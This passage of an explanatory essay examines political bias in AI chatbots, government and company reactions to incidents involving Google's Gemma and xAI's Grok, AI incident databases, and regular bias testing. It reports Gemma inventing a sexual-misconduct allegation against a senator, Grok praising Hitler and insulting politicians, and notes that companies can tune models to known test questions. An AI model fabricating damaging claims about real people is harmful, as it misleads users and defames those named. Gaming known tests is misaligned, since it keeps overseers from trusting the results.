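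Google reacted even faster to a senator. In late October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the company in a letter that Gemma, one of its smaller open models, had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept it available to them by other routes. The company said Gemma was not meant for factual questions from the public.

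Blackburn called the answer part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. The answer was certainly false and damaging, but small models produce false claims about people of every political opinion. Showing a bias would require comparing the model's answers about many politicians from each party. Google made that comparison harder for the public when it removed the model.

Governments' reactions to Grok's July 2025 posts depended on their laws and on whom the posts had insulted. In Turkey, where insulting the president is a crime, a court blocked some of Grok's posts about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others, and prosecutors opened an investigation. In Poland, where Grok had sworn about politicians including the prime minister, the digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission, which contacted X. In Washington, members of Congress wrote letters about antisemitism.

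All three reactions followed the same few days of misbehaviour by Grok. Turkey acted to protect a head of state from insult, and could have done the same if Grok had insulted every politician equally. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok in January 2026, but this followed the scandal over sexualised images, which raised clearer legal questions than political slant does.

### How databases collect incidents

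Someone checking whether these cases are typical might turn to the AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020. It collects cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. Members of the public submit links, mostly to news stories, and editors decide whether each describes a new incident or one already listed. Tay is one of the earliest entries.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, largely automates the collection of AI incidents in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software scans large numbers of news articles, picks out those that seem to describe harm from AI and groups articles about the same event. This makes the monitor faster and larger than a collection editors build by hand, but it can include only what news outlets have published.

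Both collections therefore overrepresent outrageous answers, which reporters prefer to dull ones. They also miss failures in languages that the news sources barely cover. A rise in the number of recorded incidents could mean that models are behaving worse, that more people use them or that more reporters write about AI.

The concept of an incident fits political bias poorly, because an incident is a single event and a slant is usually a pattern across many answers. GPT-5.5 showed a clear lean in the Post's test, but it could have done so without any single answer harming or outraging anyone. A database of incidents could therefore contain many entries about Gemini's pictures and none about GPT-5.5's lean.

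The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation. Airlines have to report accidents whether or not anyone writes about them, and regulators know how many flights there were, so they can calculate an accident rate. AI incident databases have neither mandatory reporting nor a count of how often systems are used, which makes them a poor basis for ranking companies. They are still useful for learning how AI systems fail, since an engineer who reads about Tay will know to ask what happens when users can make a bot repeat their words.

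Hickok proposes a public reporting system linked to the feedback channels that companies selling AI to the federal government must now provide. It would catch failures that never reach the news. It would also attract organised complaints, because a campaign group that already collects slanted answers could submit hundreds of them.

### Do scandals produce accountability?

Some people defend scandals as the only thing that makes companies and governments act, and the timing gives them some support. OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations of political bias in late 2025, after Trump's order and before Vought's guidance, when both companies had a reason to show federal buyers that they took neutrality seriously. They may have planned the work anyway. But Vought's optional list gives agencies a right to ask for system prompts and bias tests, and a president probably would not have signed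 an order about either without the anger over Gemini.

Scandal alone did not produce rules, however. Three Republican senators demanded answers from Google in June 2024, and no rule followed until their party held the White House. Grok's praise of Hitler caused at least as much outrage, yet xAI signed its federal contract two months later. Who held power explains the difference between the two cases better than how bad the outputs were.

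The opposing claim is that scandals lead to rules based on anecdotes and reward whoever complains loudest. Starbuck's advisory role and Gemma's removal fit this claim well. So do the order's three examples, which don't show how often models behave that way. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal to its 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the Commission's powers.

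An anecdote can still lead to a reasonable rule. Most measurements find that the big American models lean left, so the general suspicion behind the order was better founded than its choice of evidence suggests. The order's principles also apply to slant in either direction. The harm from relying on anecdotes is mainly in what the guidance leaves out. Someone who started from the measurements would have required bias tests and treated the user guides as optional.

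### Regular testing as an alternative

Under a testing rule, a regulator or buyer would choose the questions in advance, repeat them on a schedule and publish every result, including the unremarkable ones. This avoids most of the selection bias in viral outputs. The testing need not cost much. Anthropic's test of 1,350 pairs requires 2,700 answers per model. Running it monthly on ten models would require 324,000 answers a year, which would cost about $32,000 at ten cents each, including automated grading.

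The effect of testing rules depends heavily on their details. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Researchers who checked 391 employers in early 2024 found only 18 published audits, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess their risks every year and pay for an independent audit. Those risks include effects on elections and public debate, but the law doesn't set a measure of political slant.

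China tests chatbots' political answers more thoroughly than any of these places. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should keep at least 500 questions for a model to refuse, and check that it refuses at least 95% of a sample. This testing is regular and numerical, and it helps enforce the party line. Testing can make a model consistent with a standard, but a government that tests for neutrality could choose a standard that suits it.

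Companies can also train a model to do well on test questions they already know. Hickok makes this objection to relying on industry benchmarks, and it applies to official ones too. Keeping some questions secret would help, but the public would then have to trust the tester. A panel with members from both parties could write the secret questions and publish them after each round, so critics could check whether the questions were fair.

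Tests would also miss rare or brief failures, such as Grok's praise of Hitler, but each incident can supply new questions for the next round of tests. After Gemini's pictures, for example, a tester could have asked every company's image generator for historical figures from many countries. The results would have shown whether Google's mistake was unusual, which nobody could learn from the screenshots.
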